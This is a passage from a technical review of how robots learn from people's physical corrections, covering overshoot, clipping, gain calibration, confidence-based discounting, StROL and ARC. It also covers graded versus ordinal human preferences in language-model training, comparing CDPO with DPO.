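The size of a correction is therefore most useful when the robot is far from the target, if the person can judge large distances well. The advantage shrinks if her error grows with the distance. With an error of 30 per cent, a 10-centimetre push has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, but the robot can still use it to estimate roughly how far to move, which it couldn't do from "more" alone.

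### What a sign leaves out

A sign also can't convey urgency. A person says "left" both when a robot arm is passing slightly too close to a laptop and when it is about to knock over a glass bowl. The robot could fix the first problem on its next attempt, but it has to respond to the second immediately.

Trade-offs are even harder to learn from signs alone. Suppose she pushes the arm away from a laptop and later away from a vase. If the two objects are then placed too close together for the arm to keep its distance from both, the signs of those corrections don't show which object it should favour. Another correction in the gap would help, because moving away from one object means moving towards the other. Jin and colleagues' method can likewise learn the weights of several features from directions alone, because each correction applies to a plan in which the features compete.

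Ngui and colleagues suggest asking people for a change that makes the behaviour only just acceptable. If someone will accept a detour of up to 10 centimetres to gain 4 centimetres of clearance, the two are worth about the same to her. The robot can learn how much she cares about clearance relative to path length without having to interpret how hard she pushed. Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested this way of finding weights.

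### Should people grade a language model's answers?

The same problem comes up in training language models. A common method is to show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these choices can't show which model is best overall. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, and another improves the style of two less important answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and the style improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better.

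The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two people can agree about which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They make identical choices, so any training program that sees only those choices must select the same model for both people, and that model is wrong for one of them.

Standard methods do estimate how much better an answer is, using the Bradley-Terry model:

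$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(y_1)-r(y_2)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the score of an answer, so the larger the difference in scores, the more often people should choose the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model treats removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as equally large improvements, because nearly everyone will prefer the better answer in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, which is too few to show how often people would make it.

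They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Their program learns scores whose differences match the stated amounts $w_i$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

They also adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without first training a separate scoring program. Their version, CDPO, trains on the amounts instead of the choices.

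In the first experiment, people compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. CDPO matched their preference in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO in 83 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO matched the person's preference in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with both counted as matching when the person was indifferent. This supports the argument directly, but only for very small differences between models.

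The second experiment used a scoring program instead of people, and CDPO's average score was 50 per cent higher than DPO's. But CDPO received the exact score differences, without the noise or exaggeration in human judgements.

With the real payment data, the benefit was smaller. On new pairs, CDPO favoured the better answer 51.6 per cent of the time and DPO 51.1 per cent. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by how much people would pay, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. CDPO did worse on differences of style, as expected if it concentrates on more important differences. On a standard test against GPT-4, the share of comparisons won rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent with CDPO, which Whitfill and Slocum report as a 55 per cent increase.

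The main objection to graded judgements is that people may be bad at giving them. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), some people compared items directly and others scored them. Comparisons derived from the scores were usually wrong more often than the direct ones, and scoring took longer. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) suggests that people don't compare two things by first scoring each of them.

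Asking what someone would pay for an improvement avoids part of this problem, because she still compares two answers. People in Whitfill and Slocum's study said that stating an amount took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing between the answers. But they never had to pay, so they could exaggerate freely. If someone doubles every amount, the program can correct for it by dividing her amounts by their spread, but this doesn't work if she exaggerates only when an answer alarms her.

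The proof also applies only to choices made separately for each prompt. A choice between whole models can settle a trade-off, as the first experiment's final question shows. This limit matters less for a robot than for a language model, because even a single correction to a robot's path can involve several competing features.

### Clipping large corrections

A robot can use size without letting a few large corrections dominate. The simplest way is to clip each correction's pull on the estimate at a limit. In the example with the startled push, the end points were 13, 14, 15, 17 and 51. With a limit of 3 centimetres, the estimate is 15.5, because the pulls of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 3 add up to zero. This is much closer to the 15 she wants than the average of 22.

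Clipping loses little efficiency when the errors are normally distributed. With a limit of about 1.35 standard deviations, the clipped estimate is 95 per cent as efficient as the average, while the median is 64 per cent as efficient. *Smoothed Quantile Estimation via Interpolation to the Mean* looks for an estimator between the median and the average for the same reason.

The designer has to choose the limit, however, and the right limit changes as the robot improves. A limit of 10 centimetres is sensible when the cup is 12 centimetres from where it should be. When the cup is 1 centimetre off, the same limit allows a push ten times too long. A limit based on the person's recent corrections could shrink as they do, but it might also block a large correction she intends, such as one made after someone moves the laptop.

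When a correction has several axes, the program should scale them all down by the same factor, which keeps the direction, instead of clipping each axis separately. Limiting each axis of $(6, -2)$ to 3 gives $(3, -2)$, which points 34 degrees below horizontal instead of 18.

A smoother alternative multiplies a correction of length $m$ by $c/(c+m)$. With $c = 10$ centimetres, pushes of 2, 10 and 50 centimetres become 1.7, 5 and 8.3 centimetres. Ngui and colleagues use a similar formula for the positions of objects around the gripper, so that large or distant objects don't dominate, and note that the formula weakens the signal. Researchers do not seem to have tested either form of clipping by itself on people's corrections to a robot.

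### Dividing out a person's gain

Clipping does not help when a person regularly pushes a little too far. A program could estimate her gain, which is the length of her correction divided by the error she is correcting. It could ask her to move the gripper to a few visible targets, the same way she will later correct it, and compare her movements with the true distances.

Suppose her gain is 1.5 and the cup is 12 centimetres from where she wants it. She pushes 18 centimetres, the program divides by 1.5, and the plan moves 12 centimetres. Later her gain changes, perhaps because she gets used to the arm or an engineer makes it less stiff. If the program still divides by $\hat g = 1.5$ when her gain is $g$, each correction multiplies the error by $1 - g/\hat g$. The table shows the error after one, two and three corrections. A negative number means the cup has gone too far.

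| Current gain | Dividing by 1.5 (cm) | Not dividing (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | −6, 3, −1.5 |
| 1.0 | 4, 1.3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2.4 | −7.2, 4.3, −2.6 | −16.8, 23.5, −32.9 |
| 3.3 | −14.4, 17.3, −20.7 | −27.6, 63.5, −146 |

An outdated estimate usually just slows the robot, and the errors grow only if her gain is more than twice the estimate. It does more harm when a program stores each correction as an exact target. If her gain has fallen to 1.0, her first push produces a target 4 centimetres short of what she wants, and that target stays in the training data.

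The program can also update its estimate without knowing where she wants the cup. If her first push has length $m_1$ and the program moves the plan by $m_1/\hat g$, her next push should be $m_2 = m_1(1 - g/\hat g)$. Rearranging gives

$$g = \hat g\left(1 - \frac{m_2}{m_1}\right).$$

When her gain is 2.4, she first pushes 28.8 centimetres and then 17.3 back, so $m_2/m_1$ is −0.6 and the formula gives the correct 2.4. But if she pushes harder the second time because she thinks the robot ignored her, the formula underestimates her gain. The program then divides her later pushes by too small a number, and the robot moves too far.

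Dividing also doesn't correct overshoot caused by a delay, because that overshoot stays the same size as the error shrinks. If a delay adds 2.5 centimetres to every push and the program divides by 1.5, the plan eventually swings between 1.25 centimetres too far and 1.25 centimetres too near. The program should subtract 2.5 centimetres instead. It needs calibration targets at several distances to distinguish constant overshoot from overshoot proportional to the error.

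The closest evidence comes from judgements rather than movements. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, and Yu and colleagues' program for rating a robot improved when it adjusted the scores to each person. Dividing each person's pushes by their standard deviation would be risky, because someone with a badly behaved robot makes larger corrections than someone with a good one, and the division would remove that difference as if it were exaggeration.

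### Discounting what the robot cannot explain

Another possibility is to judge each correction separately and learn less from the doubtful ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use the confidence estimate $\hat\beta$ from the first section, which is low when a smaller push could have produced the same change in the features that the robot measures. From this, the program calculates a probability $p$ that the person meant to correct one of those features. It then changes the weights by only a fraction $w$ of the usual amount:

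$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,w\,\Delta\Phi, \qquad w = \frac{p\,e^{-\hat\theta'^{\mathsf T}\Delta\Phi}}{p\,e^{-\hat\theta'^{\mathsf T}\Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\left(\frac{\lambda}{\pi}\right)^{k/2}e^{-\lambda\|\Delta\Phi\|^2}}.$$

$\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the feature totals, $k$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ is a constant. The first equation has a minus sign because the weights measure cost. The program learns from the whole correction if $p$ is 1 and learns nothing if $p$ is 0.

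Bobu and colleagues tested this discounting with 12 people who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. In half the tasks, the robot did not measure the property that people were asked to correct. Discounting led to significantly better behaviour than full updates in these tasks and made no significant difference in the others. People also noticed less unintended learning with discounting.

The method doesn't protect the robot from overshoot, since confidence stays high when a push goes too far in the right direction. The second equation gives more weight to large corrections, because it models irrelevant pushes as changing the measured features only slightly. Suppose there is one feature, $\lambda$ is 1, $p$ is 0.1 and the first exponential is close to 1. Then $w$ is 0.20 when the feature changes by 0.5, but 0.91 when it changes by 2. A startled shove could therefore count almost fully, even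 though its initial probability of being relevant was only 10 per cent.

### Training the update rule on imperfect people

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, change the update rule itself so that it can cope with poor corrections. They start from the condition for an update to bring the weights closer to the true ones. If $e$ is the error in the weights, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\tilde g$ the update, the condition is

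$$\alpha^2\|\tilde g\|^2 - 2\alpha\,(e\cdot\tilde g) < 0.$$

This is the same as $\|\alpha\tilde g\| < 2\|e\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the update and the error. It is the earlier limit on the length of a helpful push, applied to weights instead of distances.

The new update is $\tilde g = g + \hat g$, where $g$ is the ordinary update and $\hat g$ is an adjustment from a neural network. Before the robot is used with people, the program simulates people with different preferences, adds random errors to their corrections, and trains the network to satisfy the condition as often and as strongly as possible. The adjustment can't be larger than the ordinary update, so the network can cancel an update or double it, but can't reverse it.

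The network isn't given the true error when it adjusts the weight, so it has to rely on what people usually want. Suppose they usually want a weight of either −1 (avoid the laptop) or 1 (ignore it), and the robot starts at 0. One person's push would change the weight to −0.6 and another's to −1.7. The network can move both to −1, correcting an undershoot and an overshoot. But if someone wants −0.6, the network will still move her robot's weight towards −1.

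In a study with 12 people, Mehta and colleagues compared this method with one that changes a single feature at a time and one that ignores corrections the known features can't explain. Their method led to better behaviour and needed less correction time. With both of the others, some people gave up after a few corrections. But the training had included the weights for two of the three tasks, which gave their method an advantage. When the simulated preferences differed from those in training, it did no better than existing methods.

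These tests don't measure how well it handles ordinary overshoot, because the simulated errors had the same average and spread regardless of the correction's size. A person with a gain of 1.5 makes larger errors when she makes larger corrections. The designer could simulate such people instead, but would first have to know how people's gains vary.

### Better than the plan

A more cautious reading of a correction is that the person prefers the new motion to the old one, without necessarily thinking it is the best. Wang uses these preferences to train a value function, which scores the robot's behaviour. One version compares the two motions as a whole. Another compares them at 30 matched points and was much better at working out which goal people had in mind.

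This reading holds even when the person overshoots by a lot. In the first section's example, the plan passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and the person wants 15, so the comparison stays true unless she pushes past 25.

The size of her push still matters. If being too near is as bad as being too far, her preference for 19 centimetres over 5 means she wants more than 12, the midpoint. The direction alone would show only that she wants more than 5. A longer push therefore rules out more distances, but a push to 27 would imply that she wants more than 16 and rule out the distance she actually wants.

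Comparing the motions at 30 points requires every part of the correction to be better than the matching part of the plan. That isn't the case when a person swings the arm too far on the way to the right place. Wang has not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so it isn't clear how much such mistakes would affect the robot's behavior.

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, make the same comparison and add another. Their program generates small variations of the corrected motion and learns to rank the person's version above them. If she pushes to 19 centimetres, it learns that 19 is better than both 18 and 20. This again treats the size of the correction as intended, including any overshoot.

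Their method learns its scores with a neural network, so it doesn't need a list of features in advance. Simulated people taught it three tasks on a real arm. The method did as well as or worse than two existing methods when the robot knew all the relevant features, and mostly better when some were missing. But the simulated people gave ideal corrections, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone overcorrects.

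### Letting reward set the amount

If a robot can measure its own success, it can use corrections to decide what to try and then find the right amount by experiment. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, do this with ARC (Adaptive Residual Correction), which adds small adjustments to a policy that otherwise stays the same. A person first watches the robot for 8 to 10 attempts at each task and adjusts its movements with a handheld controller when necessary. ARC learns three things from these corrections:

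- **When to adjust:** a program learns to recognise the moments just before people step in.
- **Which way to adjust:** the corrections usually combine the arm's seven joints in the same few ways, so ARC explores only two or three directions.
- **How far to explore:** the usual size of the corrections along each direction sets the range.

The robot then practises by itself. In each attempt it chooses one direction, forwards or backwards, and makes the same adjustment whenever the program predicts that a person would step in. Reinforcement learning uses the successes and failures to find the best adjustment for each situation. Someone who always pushes twice as far as she should doubles the range's width but doesn't give the robot a wrong target.

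Singh and colleagues compared ARC with the original policy and with a program that learned to copy the corrections.

| Task | Original policy | Copying corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Overall, ARC raised the success rate from 33 to 75 per cent, while copying the corrections did slightly worse than ignoring them. Unlike the copying program, ARC had also practised by itself, and the copying program could move the joints in any combination. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using reward to set the amount.

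Singh and colleagues also trained a copying program with the same directions and limits as ARC, and compared the adjustments the two would make in the same situations. The copying program's adjustments were typically 3.7 times as large as ARC's. ARC's training penalises large adjustments, so this ratio doesn't measure how far people overshoot. The two programs also agreed on the sign along the main direction only 38 per cent of the time, so they differed in more than size. But the copying program predicted people's corrections poorly, so the disagreement doesn't show that people pushed the wrong way.

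Unusually large corrections can still affect ARC's choice of directions. The calculation squares each correction, so a push five times as large as the others counts 25 times as much. In these experiments, leaving out any one attempt hardly changed the directions, which suggests that no single push dominated.

ARC also needs a way to measure success. A robot can check whether a tray is in place, but it has no sensor that can detect whether a cup passed the laptop at the distance the person wanted. For preferences like that, it has to learn the amount from her.
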